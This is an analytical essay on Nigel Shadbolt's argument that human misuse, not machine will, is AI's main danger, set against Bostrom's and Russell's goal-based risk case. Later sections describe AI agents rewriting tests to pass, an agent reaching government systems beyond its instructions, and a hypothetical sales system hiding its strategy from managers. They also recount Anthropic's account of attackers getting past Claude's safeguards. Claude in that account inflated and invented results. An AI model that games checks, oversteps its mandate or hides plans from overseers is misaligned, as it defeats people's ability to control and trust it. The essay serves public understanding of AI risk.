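# Nigel Shadbolt's argument that human misuse, not superintelligence, is AI's real danger

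## Who Nigel Shadbolt is and which fears he was answering

Sir Nigel Shadbolt (born 1956) is a British computer scientist who has worked on artificial intelligence since the late 1970s. He and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, founded the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that promotes the sharing and trustworthy use of data. Since at least 2014 he has argued that people should fear "natural stupidity", his label for the human failings that make AI dangerous, rather than a revolt of intelligent machines. He wrote the best-known statement of this view, *The Digital Ape* (2018), with Roger Hampson, a former council chief executive.

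### From philosophy to expert systems

In Archives of IT's oral-history interview *Sir Nigel Shadbolt* (2017), Shadbolt begins the story of his career with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he saw when he was eleven or twelve. The film's murderous computer caught his attention, but he wanted to build a machine that could play chess or understand language, and was less sure about "the self-aware, paranoid bit". He was recalling this almost fifty years later and may have tidied the memory, but the distinction he drew between competence and malice is close to the position he later defended as a professor.

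Shadbolt read philosophy and psychology at Newcastle University and graduated in 1978. The logician Geoff Midgley introduced him to the question of whether programs could capture human abilities, especially language. Geoff's wife, the well-known moral philosopher Mary Midgley, worried about science that advanced without anyone asking what it was for, and she thought some research needed a strong moral code. Shadbolt wrote his final-year thesis on the prospects for AI, and in 2017 he still credited Mary Midgley with teaching him to ask ethical questions about his own work.

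Shadbolt went to Edinburgh for his doctorate because, by his account, it had the only department of artificial intelligence in Europe. It was a bad time to arrive. In 1973 the mathematician Sir James Lighthill had reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and found that it had fallen far short of its promises, partly because methods that solved toy problems failed as the number of possibilities grew. In 1978 the department was still at real risk of closure. Shadbolt gives much of the credit for its rescue to Japan, whose plans for intelligent computers in the early 1980s frightened Western governments into funding programmes of their own. Within about five years he had watched officials dismiss AI and then spend heavily on it for fear of a rival, which may have left him wary of confident forecasts in either direction.

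In 1983 he joined the psychology department at Nottingham, where he set up an AI group and worked on expert systems. An expert system gives advice in one specialised field by applying rules that human experts have supplied. Its knowledge base holds the rules, mostly of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". Its inference engine applies a rule whose conditions match the facts of a case, adds the conclusion to those facts, and repeats until it reaches an answer or no more rules apply. Some systems instead work backwards from a possible answer to the facts that would support it. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, did this with several hundred rules to suggest which bacteria had infected a patient and which antibiotics to give.

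Building the engine was easier than supplying it with knowledge, because experts often cannot say how they reach a decision. Somebody has to draw the knowledge out of them, structure it and write it as code. This work, known as knowledge engineering, was Shadbolt's speciality, and it helped to have psychologists nearby who knew how to test one method against another. His group's systems were used in defence and finance, and one in brewing. Another, which turned the diagram of a chemical process into a three-dimensional design for a plant, ended up with the American software company AspenTech.

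The brewing system could not have helped to design the chemical plant. Each program had its own experts and rules, and anyone who wanted to add a second skill had to start again. These were all narrow AI, systems that do one kind of task and cannot transfer their skill to others. After fifteen years of such work, it would be natural to see AI as a set of separate tools, with no central faculty that might grow, let alone form wishes. Shadbolt talked about the field in much this way in a late 2013 interview, TechWeekEurope's *Free Data Can Be ‘As Valuable As You Can Imagine’*, describing machine learning and data mining as methods that came out of AI laboratories and that others could use to analyse data. Four years later he told Archives of IT that researchers had "no sense" of what a general theory of AI would look like.

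He did not think general intelligence (the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks) was impossible. In the same interview he called human beings an "existence proof" that a system can solve problems effectively in many settings. But the image of a shelf of tools fits systems that people write by hand, rule by rule, better than it fits systems that learn from data, because nobody decides in advance exactly what a learning system will be able to do.

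### The web, open data and Oxford

Shadbolt moved to the University of Southampton in 2000 and worked with Berners-Lee on the Semantic Web, a scheme for labelling web pages so that a program could tell, for instance, that a heading is the name of a conference. In 2006 they and colleagues including Wendy Hall launched "web science", the study of the web as a social system as well as a technical one. They had learned from their own projects that engineering seldom decided whether a system succeeded, and that regulation, incentives, economics and human habit mattered more. This may be the part of his career that best explains his later argument about AI, because he was already putting people at the centre of his account of why technology goes well or badly, years before he responded to fears of superintelligence.

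Shadbolt saw a good example of the same lesson in his work on open government data. Gordon Brown, then prime minister, appointed him and Berners-Lee as advisers in 2009. Their site, data.gov.uk, opened with about 300 public datasets and had some 40,000 by 2017. One was a list of cycling accident blackspots that the transport department had kept in a spreadsheet. Within days of its release, someone had built an app that steered cyclists around them. He and Berners-Lee founded the ODI in 2012 with £10 million of public money. He saw the harmful side at Garlik, a company based on his research, which warned customers when their personal details appeared online where identity thieves could find them.

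In 2015 he became Principal of Jesus College, Oxford, and a research professor in the university's computer science department. The university also asked him to lead the creation of its ethics institute for AI, according to Oxford Martin School's profile *Professor Nigel Shadbolt*. His time at the college ended in the summer of 2026. University of Oxford's *Jesus College, Oxford announces the appointment of a new Principal* (2025) named the diplomat Lindsay Skoll as his successor from 1 August.

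Shadbolt still holds several senior posts. ODI's *Sir Nigel Shadbolt in conversation*, a notice for an event in November 2026, lists him as the institute's Executive Chair and as a member of the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister. He has also chaired AI@Oxford Research since November 2025. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt appointed Chair of AI@Oxford Research* (2025), his duties there include promoting the university's AI research and attracting large investments in it. He therefore talks about the dangers of AI as one of its official champions, which is relevant to judging his argument but doesn't refute it.

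### The alarm of 2014 and 2015

Three public warnings shaped the debate that Shadbolt joined. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that machines may come to far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, perhaps soon after matching them. He thought the default result would be catastrophe unless people took great care over the machines' goals.

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He reasoned that such a machine could redesign itself faster and faster, while people, limited by slow biological evolution, would fall behind.

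The open letter of January 2015 was milder than much of the press coverage suggested. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, organised it, and Hawking and many leading AI researchers signed it. They said AI had advanced far enough for researchers to work on making it reliable and beneficial as well as more capable. The accompanying research agenda ranged from employment, law and autonomous weapons to the long-term problem of control.

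Of the three, Bostrom made the most detailed case. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, set out its steps in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a mind as able as Einstein's could want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis adds that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Together, the two theses imply that a machine can be dangerous without malice. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI that is ordered to keep people safe and happy and so entombs them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

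Bostrom separately considers how quickly such a machine might arrive. He treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). The system may eventually supply most of that effort, for example by doing its own AI research. Growth could then become very fast if the difficulty does not rise to match.

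Many people doubted this at the time for substantive reasons, three of which Brundage reports. The economist Robin Hanson thought that intelligence is a collection of many good mental modules, so no single project could improve it vastly faster than the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed the book chapter by chapter, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably speeds up its development. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might set a limit for both machines and people. Hanson's view of intelligence is similar to the one that expert systems suggest, in which AI is a collection of separate tools.

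Brundage was more critical of a cruder reply, common in newspapers, that the worry was absurd because existing AI was limited. Bostrom had accepted that highly intelligent machines might be decades away, but he argued that making them safe could be hard enough to justify starting early. If Shadbolt relies on what AI could not yet do in 2014, he has to answer Bostrom's argument.

### Three kinds of harm and two claims

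People on both sides of this debate use "danger" for quite different things. Three terms help to keep them apart.

- *Misuse* is harm that someone intends and uses AI to bring about. Example: bots sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to a British government consultation in 2023 that covered a ban on disposable vapes, according to ODI's *Trust issues*.
- *Careless deployment* is harm that nobody intends, and that comes from giving a system a job or an authority it should not have had. Example: between 2013 and 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse claimants of fraud, often with no person checking, and most of the accusations that the state later reviewed were wrong.
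- *Loss of control* is harm from a system that pursues ends its makers and users did not want and that they cannot readily stop. Example, in part: in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into systems at four Australian government bodies, as ODI's *Scope creep* recounts.

The Australian case may fit the definition only in part. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and choosing its own actions. This one went beyond what OpenAI had asked of it, which meets the first half of the definition. The second half is doubtful because OpenAI later paused training of its newest models after reviewing this and other incidents, and the Australian prime minister said that nothing sensitive had been compromised. Someone else could reasonably call the episode careless deployment, on the grounds that OpenAI gave the agent too much freedom.

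Shadbolt argues that machines will not turn on us of their own accord and that the danger lies in what people do with them. These claims need separate tests, because a person can accept the second and still reject the first. Human fraud, however common, does not make loss of control any less likely.

Each claim also has a modest and an ambitious version. The modest claim about machines is that they will not develop resentment or a lust for power, and Bostrom's argument does not depend on their developing either. The ambitious claim is that no machine will pursue harmful ends unless a person wanted it to or carelessly let it. Bostrom seems to disagree with this, but whether he does depends on what counts as careless. Somebody who builds a superintelligence and gives it a badly chosen goal has been careless too. If natural stupidity covers that case, the claim about people is true almost by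 definition, and Bostrom could accept it.

The claim that people are the danger could mean that they are the only danger or the one that most deserves attention now. Cases of misuse and careless deployment, however many there are, support the second reading much better than the first.

### His main statements, 2014 to 2026

- 2014: the earliest known statement of the view, while he was Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Southampton.
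- April 2015: an interview with Jim Al-Khalili on *The Life Scientific*, BBC Radio 4.
- 12 October 2017: the oral-history interview with Archives of IT.
- 2018: publication of *The Digital Ape*.
- November 2019: the opening talk at Oxford's first Ethics in AI seminar, which survives in a transcript from the University of Oxford (2019).
- February 2022: "Can AI be ethical?", a webinar for the British Computer Society, or BCS.
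- May 2024: publication of *As If Human*, a second book with Hampson.
- 25 November 2024: a public conversation about that book with the biologist Charles Godfray, Oxford Martin School's *As If Human* (2024).
- 27 February 2025: an Oxford colloquium on "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", which appears in OxTalks' *Sir Nigel Shadbolt*.
- 31 March 2025: a festival talk, Oxford Literary Festival's *As if Human*.
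- 12 November 2025: a statement on becoming Chair of AI@Oxford Research.
- 7 October 2026: an interview with the Chinese news agency Xinhua at the World Summit AI in the Netherlands, published by Shao (2026), in *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*.
- 25 November 2026: the date that the ODI set for a webinar with him on data and AI.

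## Why he thought machines would not turn on us

Shadbolt argued in the Guardian twice in 2015 that machines would not turn on us, first in an article early in the year and then in remarks to the science journalist Ian Sample in June. He reasoned roughly that AI had succeeded only at narrow tasks, that nobody knew how to build general intelligence, and that people who thought machines were becoming conscious were seeing minds where there were none. Without a mind, a machine had no will of its own, so it would do great damage only if people put it in a position to.

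### From narrow machines to no volition

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the classic narrow machine, able to play chess and do nothing else. Kasparov later explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that the pioneers of computer chess had dreamed of a machine with human creativity and intuition. They got one that examined 200 million moves a second and won by calculation.

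Watson, the IBM system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, looked broader because it took questions on almost any subject. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Yorick Wilks (2019), a British AI researcher who specialised in language, attributed its victory largely to the buzzer, which Watson could press without waiting for a nerve signal to travel from brain to arm. He thought the rest came from shallow techniques, polished by IBM for years, for finding answers in a fixed collection of documents without any understanding of the text.

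The Atari player from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a harder case for Shadbolt. In 2015 DeepMind showed that one program could learn dozens of video games from the screen and the score, without anyone writing rules for each game. But DeepMind used the same learning method to train a new network for each game, so skill at *Space Invaders* did not help with the next one.

Sample's article mentioned game-playing software of this kind just before it turned to Shadbolt, whose remarks appear in a blog excerpt, Hot Air's *Will the machines ever rise up?* (2015). Shadbolt complained that brilliant scientists and entrepreneurs talked as if the goal were "only two decades away". He said that anyone who toured the algorithms would realise "how much they are not doing". This was a fair description of AI in 2015, but it is weaker as a forecast, because knowing what today's algorithms lack does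 little to help predict how fast anyone will supply it.

Shadbolt's main reason was that AI still lacked an account of general intelligence. He told Archives of IT in 2017 that no general theory of AI was in sight and that "we're not going to wake up tomorrow and decide we're irrelevant", because so much remained to be understood about the system behind human thought and the sense of self. He and Hampson make the same argument in *The Digital Ape*, which Jairaj Singh quotes in a review written for The Book Review India and published by EducationWorld. They write that machines "have no selves" and that, apart from a few isolated abilities, we do not understand our own heads well enough to begin modelling them. They also describe AI as poor at common-sense reasoning and "bad at generalising".

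Shadbolt assumed that people must understand the human mind before they can build a machine with equally general intelligence. That assumption would come easily to a knowledge engineer like him, who could put into a machine only the knowledge he had first drawn out of an expert.

Shadbolt thought so many clever people were frightened of machines because we too readily see minds in them. Kasparov is a good example. In 1996, after losing one game to an earlier version of Deep Blue in a match he went on to win, he wrote that he had sensed a "new kind of intelligence" across the table. By the time he wrote his later account, he saw only brute calculation, though the machines had changed much less than his view of them.

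Despite his slogan about stupidity, Shadbolt told Sample that people could certainly build systems that threatened human existence. He said we might "inadvertently give them control over parts of our lives", and they might then do things we did not expect. He denied only that they would do so "on their own volition".

### *The Digital Ape* and the power switch

Shadbolt had written academic papers on these subjects for years and wanted to reach a general audience, he said in the University of Oxford's *The Digital Ape published today*. The title of the book, *The Digital Ape*, refers to *The Naked Ape* (1967), in which the zoologist Desmond Morris described humans as primates whose behaviour still reflects their ancestry. "We were very keen in this book to locate ourselves" in the digital world, Shadbolt told New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, in the interview *Don't fear robots, worry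 about big data* (2018).

He and Hampson draw a second reason for calm from prehistory. Our ancestors were using tools nearly three million years before *Homo sapiens* appeared, so our species has never lived without them. People changed their tools, and over many generations using tools changed human brains. Kirkus Reviews' *The Digital Ape* quotes the phrase "each shaping the other over the millennia". Shadbolt and Hampson see intelligent machines as the latest of these tools and expect us to stay in charge of them. Hay Festival also paired ancient tool use with continued human control when it advertised Shadbolt's talk there in May 2018. Oxford University Press, which published the American edition of Shadbolt and Hampson's *The Digital Ape* (2019), went further and promised that people would master their tools "no matter how complicated they become".

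The history is good evidence that humans and tools depend on each other, but it is poor evidence that humans will keep control. If tools did rewire our ancestors' brains, nobody planned it, and humans and tools were shaping each other long before computers. Tools like the hand axe also do nothing until someone picks them up, so their history is a weak basis for predicting how people will manage tools that select their own actions.

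Shadbolt and Hampson also argue, more concretely, that humans control "the supply of silicon and aluminum and the power switch". In a 1951 passage that Wilks quotes, Alan Turing had already imagined people keeping machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments. That works if somebody notices the moment and can do without the machine. A hospital that has handed its records, rotas and prescriptions to one system cannot easily turn it off. And if Bostrom is right that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay in operation, a sufficiently capable one would try to keep people from noticing the moment.

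The authors offered reassurance only for a limited period. In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, they put self-aware machines far in the future and jealous or malevolent ones even further off, and their comparison with natural stupidity covers the next 50 years. Shadbolt told RNZ that machines clever enough to overtake us were very far away, if possible at all. That doubt is hard to reconcile with his remark, only eight months earlier, that human beings are an existence proof of broad problem-solving. Perhaps he meant that such machines were possible in principle but that people might never manage to build them.

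Reviewers liked the book mostly for its calm. Kirkus gave it a star and called it "upbeat—even reassuring". In *Nature*, Barbara Kiser praised Shadbolt and Hampson for a "superb survey" that cleared away dire warnings of technological Armageddon. The *Weekend Australian*'s reviewer was more interested in the prehistory and credited them with arguing that tools have largely shaped human beings. Singh thought they did well to put fears of a machine awakening to rest, but he also thought our devices had enslaved us. Neither he nor Kirkus's reviewer asked whether a machine with no self could still pursue a harmful goal.

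### Generality, self-awareness and goals

That question matters because Shadbolt's argument does not clearly separate three properties. Generality is breadth of skill. Self-awareness is having experiences and a sense of oneself as the one who has them. Pursuing a goal means choosing actions based on how well they are likely to achieve a result.

A thing can have any of these without the others. A dog is probably aware of a good deal but cannot do intellectual work such as accounting. A language model can discuss both contract law and recipes, whether or not it is aware of anything. Deep Blue pursued checkmate but could only play chess, and as far as anyone can tell it had no awareness.

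The word "volition" blurs two meanings. It can mean conscious wanting, which Deep Blue surely lacked, or choosing actions that nobody specified, which Deep Blue did at every move, since IBM's engineers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. Choosing its own moves was enough for Deep Blue to beat Kasparov in 1997, even if he was wrong to sense a mind in it.

### How a machine without a mind could do harm

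Bostrom and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, base their warnings on a machine's goals, not on consciousness. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible, which takes the Earth apart for raw material. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) reports that Russell gave the general version in the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures. If we give a superintelligent machine the wrong objective, he said, "we create a conflict that we are bound to lose".

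Many people find the paperclip example silly. Prospect has a more ordinary one from Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist who studies how machines behave, in which somebody asks a machine to sell more fertility treatment (IVF). A chain of clinics might give this task to a machine that can place advertisements and publish health articles. The figures here are invented. Of 10,000 people who plan to start a family at 30, 1,000 will need IVF, and the chain treats a fifth of those who do. If the same people wait until 38, 2,500 will need it. The machine predicts each plan's sales by multiplying the number of people who need treatment by the chain's share of them.

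| Plan | People who need IVF | Chain's share | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing new | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Advertise to people who need IVF | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Publish articles that persuade people to wait | 2,500 | 20% | 500 |

The machine picks the articles, and about 1,500 more people now have trouble conceiving. Some of them will never have a child. The machine was not aiming for this. Its calculation does not include childlessness, and making the machine self-aware would not change any figure in the table.

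The example also shows why generality matters. A narrow program that could only adjust the wording of advertisements would never have found the third plan. A much broader one would find other plans, because it could predict that the clinics' managers would stop the campaign if they understood it. A plan that hid the purpose of the articles would then score higher. Careless deployment has then begun to turn into loss of control, even though the program resents no one.

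The psychologist Steven Pinker finds such stories incoherent. Prospect reports his objection that they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He also objects that the machine must be able to rewire brains but unable to grasp what its makers meant. His point about testing is reasonable, though it relies on people being careful, which Shadbolt doubts. His point about the machine confuses understanding what people want with aiming for it. The fertility system might predict that a plan would horrify its owners, but if it scores plans by sales alone, that prediction would affect its choice only when their horror threatened sales.

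Wilks had a different complaint, that Bostrom never explains where a superintelligence would get values hostile to ours. But a machine could harm us without hostile values, and the clinics' system got its goal from the clinics. Wilks also asked why a machine that could override its programming would keep a fixed goal when people change theirs. Bostrom's answer is that an agent judges a change of goal by its current goal, and by that standard the change usually looks like a loss. It is much less certain that real systems will be consistent enough to reason this way. Wilks made a stronger argument in 2019, when he said that machine learning, as people then used it, had little to do with the goal-driven reasoners of Bostrom's book.

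### The best reply open to Shadbolt

Shadbolt could accept the fertility example and say that it supports him. People chose the goal and gave the machine access to the public, and nobody checked what it published. This matches what he told Sample about inadvertently giving systems control. *Fear humans, not artificial intelligence*, an essay on the website of the cognitive scientist Brad Love, makes the same argument. Most learning systems maximise an objective, which is easy to define in a game but often hard to define elsewhere. When they go wrong, the cause is more likely to be incompetence than malice.

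This is a good reply because it doesn't depend on machines staying narrow, and it points to things people can do, such as limiting what the system may publish or having someone approve each campaign.

But it works only where ordinary care would have been enough, since we call a mistake stupid when a sensible person would have avoided it. Rahwan worried that the people who build such a system "wouldn't even know" what strategy it had found. Russell goes further and thinks the error is the usual way of building AI, with a fixed objective that people write down in advance. He wants machines that start out unsure what people prefer, learn it from their behavior, and so have a reason to ask before acting. If he is right, a conscientious engineer using standard methods could still produce a dangerous machine, and it would be odd to blame that on stupidity. Shadbolt and Russell therefore disagree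 less about whether machines have wills than about how hard it is to give them safe goals, and Shadbolt's points about narrowness and selves do not address that difficulty.

### The premises in late 2026

The premise that AI is narrow no longer holds. A single language model can now write software, translate a contract and help plan an experiment without being rebuilt for each job. None of the separate tools Shadbolt had in mind in 2015 could have attempted that range of work.

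The claim that machines lack common sense has held up a little better. Language models now handle most everyday reasoning, so it is no longer fair to call them bad at generalising, but they still occasionally fail at things people find easy, especially when they have to interpret a picture. Shadbolt and Hampson had remarked that technology companies were struggling to teach machines things that young children do in their heads, and seeing is one of them.

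His premise about theory was largely true, and researchers still have no agreed general theory of intelligence. But they built systems with broad abilities anyway, by training very large networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, without first working out what goes on inside a human head. Shadbolt was right in 2015 about how much the algorithms were not doing, but they came to do a great deal of it in much less than two decades.

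None of this shows that the machines have selves. A wide range of abilities, a good exam score or a completed research task is not evidence of awareness or experience. Shadbolt's warning about seeing minds everywhere is probably more useful now than when he gave it, because people are far more likely to see a mind in a fluent chatbot than in a chess computer.

The claim about volition can be read in two ways. If it means that machines do not consciously want to harm us, nothing since 2015 has refuted it. But it is false if it means that they do not choose objectionable actions that nobody asked for. AI agents sometimes cheat by taking a shortcut their user would not accept, such as rewriting the test that their code is supposed to pass. The OpenAI agent that got into Australian government systems in June 2026 also went beyond its instructions.

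An agent that cheats acts like the fertility system on a small scale, pursuing the measure of success at the expense of what the user meant. Shadbolt could reply that people chose the measure and should have checked the work, but those people did not ask for the shortcut. Loss of control, however, requires an agent to resist people who try to stop it, which goes far beyond gaming a test.

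## What he meant by natural stupidity

The phrase "natural stupidity" was about forty years old when Shadbolt used it. The American AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) used it in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* to criticize his own colleagues, whose field he placed on the border of crackpottery. Among other things, he criticized the "wishful mnemonic", which Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains as an intuitive name, such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, that a researcher gives to a piece of code without evidence that the code does what the name suggests.

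Other people made the joke too. In *#ArtificialStupidity*, Knutson (2023) recalls that the psychologist Amos Tversky, who studied errors of judgement, liked to say he worked on natural stupidity instead of artificial intelligence. In *The benefits of natural stupidity*, Perlin credits the computer scientist Alan Kay with a line almost identical to Shadbolt's, but gives no date, so it is unclear who said it first.

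McDermott used "natural stupidity" to describe researchers who overrated their programs, and Tversky used it to describe everybody's mistakes. Shadbolt applied the idea more widely than either, and not only to misuse. Between 2014 and 2022 he used it to discuss weapons, decisions that people hand to machines, thoughtless uses of new systems, and the control of data by a few firms and states.

### Authority that nobody can take back

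Shadbolt gave his clearest account of the problem in a 2014 interview, Raconteur's *Network of machines in the cloud*, though the slogan doesn't appear there. Discussing household devices that make decisions for their owners, he said that whenever people delegate a decision to a machine, they should ask "do we know how to take it back" and whether they understand the limits of the authority they have given. He was not against delegating, and said that machines make fewer errors than human operators in many routine jobs.

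Understanding the limits can be difficult even for careful people. Shadbolt gave the example of simple electronic circuits designed by a genetic algorithm, which "evolves" a program or design by producing many variants, keeping the ones that work best and varying those again. Nobody could make sense of the circuits, because they exploited odd impurities in the hardware. He found this fascinating but "kind of spooky".

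On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital could not have answered either of Shadbolt's questions. The example is not his, and the software was ordinary code with no machine learning. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, reconstructed the failure in unusual detail in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's router took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. It still contained a routine called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's old "on" signal, intending to delete Power Peg at the same time. A technician missed one of the eight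 servers, and nobody checked the work.

On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, since Knight had not designed such messages as alarms. Seven servers then handled their orders correctly, but the eighth sent orders without stopping. Managers could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could halt trading. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

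| What happened | SEC's figure |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that triggered the fault | 212 |
| Trades that resulted | over 4 million |
| Shares traded | over 397 million |
| Time | about 45 minutes |
| Knight's loss | over $460 million |

The firm lost roughly $10 million per minute of trading. It later paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013). Daniel Hawke, an SEC enforcement official, said firms must ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions", which is close to what Shadbolt wanted people to ask.

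The case also weakens the reassurance in *The Digital Ape* about the power switch. People at Knight could have disconnected the router at any time, but they had no procedure for when to do so, and they left it running while they looked for the fault.

### Side effects, weapons and elites

In October 2020 Shadbolt told the interview site Thought Economics that he feared people would deploy systems inappropriately, "in our own bone headed way", or without thinking through the consequences. In his essay *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022), he gave examples from criminal justice. Police forces and courts had used machine learning to predict crime, set bail and help with sentencing, and he asked whether anyone could be sure the results were fair.

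Shadbolt still saw an existential risk, and in 2015 he gave simple killer drones at scale as an example. Such drones need very little intelligence, so he could hold this view and still think general intelligence was far away. The British computer scientist Mark Bishop took a similar position in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He thought Hawking was right that the widespread use of autonomous machines posed an existential danger, but wrong to worry about machines that outsmart us.

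In the Guardian in June 2018, Shadbolt counted weapons that can attack without human approval among the dangers. By 2022 he expected "weaponized AI" to be part of our future whatever happened, in cyberattacks and deepfakes as well as drones. Such weapons can cause harm through misuse, as when a government sends drones to kill civilians, or through careless deployment, as when its drones mistake a wedding for a convoy.

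His worry about elites predates the book. In 2014, soon after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, he objected to "intrusive and exclusive control by any agency", by which he meant Facebook and Google as well as the National Security Agency. In *The Digital Ape*, according to Kirkus Reviews, he and Hampson complained that "a dozen white American businessmen" dominated AI through companies "answerable only to themselves". A University of Bath notice for a talk on the book raised the prospect that small "digital elites make choices for the rest of us".

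Shadbolt seems to have used "stupidity" to mean something like the public's willingness to put up with companies that gather everyone's data and grow rich on it. The word fits the companies less well, since they may be behaving badly but are hardly being stupid. In 2014 he was depressed by people who "sit on their hands and say privacy is dead". In 2020 he said his greatest fear was a hopeless belief that the deal was already done and the technology too complicated for ordinary people to understand.

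### Bundy's machines that are too dumb

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, where Shadbolt took his doctorate, argued similarly in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb. People see a program beat everyone at Go and assume it must be clever in other ways. They then trust such programs outside their speciality. A medical system, for example, may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it was never built to recognise.

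Bundy thought such machines threatened individuals, not humanity, but he made a large exception for the space-based defence that the Reagan administration proposed in 1983. It would detect Soviet missiles and destroy them within seconds, too fast for any person to intervene. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably cause the system to start the war it was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but each time a person was there to stop the response.

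Shadbolt and Bundy both blame misplaced trust, but their arguments have different implications as machines improve. If the danger is that machines are dumb, as Bundy argued, smarter machines should be safer. Shadbolt's question about taking authority back gets harder, because people will give a capable system more to do and find it harder to manage without it. His argument has aged better for this reason. Bundy expected AI to remain a collection of specialists, each with large gaps, and he wanted every system to recognise when it was outside its scope and warn the user. Such warnings would still be useful, but they wouldn't protect people from a system that is competent at something harmful.

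### What the remedies need

Shadbolt's most familiar remedy is to keep a human in the loop. For this to work, the person needs enough time to decide, enough information to spot a mistake and the authority to refuse. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have approved them one by one. In systems that fast, people have to set limits in advance and let a machine enforce them. In 2014 Shadbolt wanted designers of military drones to do something like this by putting "rules of subservience" into the basic software. This works only if someone can write the rules down and check that the system obeys them.

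He also wanted what he called accountable computing, in which data carries a record of where it has been and who has had access to it. Every organisation that handles the data would have to keep the record honestly, and someone outside those organisations would need the power to inspect it and punish abuse. The record would be of little use if nobody looked at it, as happened with Knight's 97 emails.

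A record of data also doesn't explain a decision. In his 2022 essay, Shadbolt contrasted expert systems, whose rules a person can read and dispute, with deep neural networks, whose workings are spread over huge tables of numbers. He called explaining the networks "a significant challenge". In 2014 he had suggested that people should delegate authority to a system only when they understand "the full range" of its responses. Read strictly, that would forbid giving much authority to any large neural network, though he never seems to have drawn that conclusion.

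Shadbolt looked to treaties to limit dangers that cross borders. He told Thought Economics that treaties, regimes and pressure had at least prevented the worst excesses in chemical, biological and nuclear science, though not always "brilliantly or perfectly". He also praised Britain's embryology regulator as an example of people discussing the ethics before the science was complete, and he returned to that model after ChatGPT was released.

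A weapons treaty needs the main military powers to join and some way of catching cheats. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after signing it. Autonomous weapons may be even harder to police, since a software update could remove human control from a drone without changing how it looks from outside.

In February 2026 the United States, China, Russia and Israel all declined to sign a joint declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In November the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, who can act only by consensus, met in Geneva. Halfway through the meeting, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia objected,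 and the talks collapsed early on 21 November, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the countries will keep talking until 2028, but without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### A spy with a capable assistant

The best-documented recent case of misuse strongly supports Shadbolt's claim about people. In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did an estimated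 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. These figures are Anthropic's estimates of how its own product was abused, and it could see only what happened on its own systems.

The spies chose the targets, and Claude pursued no goals other than theirs. They bypassed its training against harmful behaviour by pretending to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

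The attack is more awkward for Shadbolt in that it had a human in the loop. A person approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, and later decided which data to steal. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Human approval protects people from a machine's mistakes, but not from a spy who is operating the machine.

The case is also awkward for Bundy's argument, because the machine's dumbness protected the victims. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything. Models have since become much better at this kind of work, and Anthropic was still publishing reports on misuse in September 2026.

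### Whose mistake is a machine that nobody can control?

None of these cases addresses the main objection to Shadbolt's argument, which is that people would be to blame for a dangerous superintelligence as well as for misuse, because building a machine they cannot control is also a human mistake.

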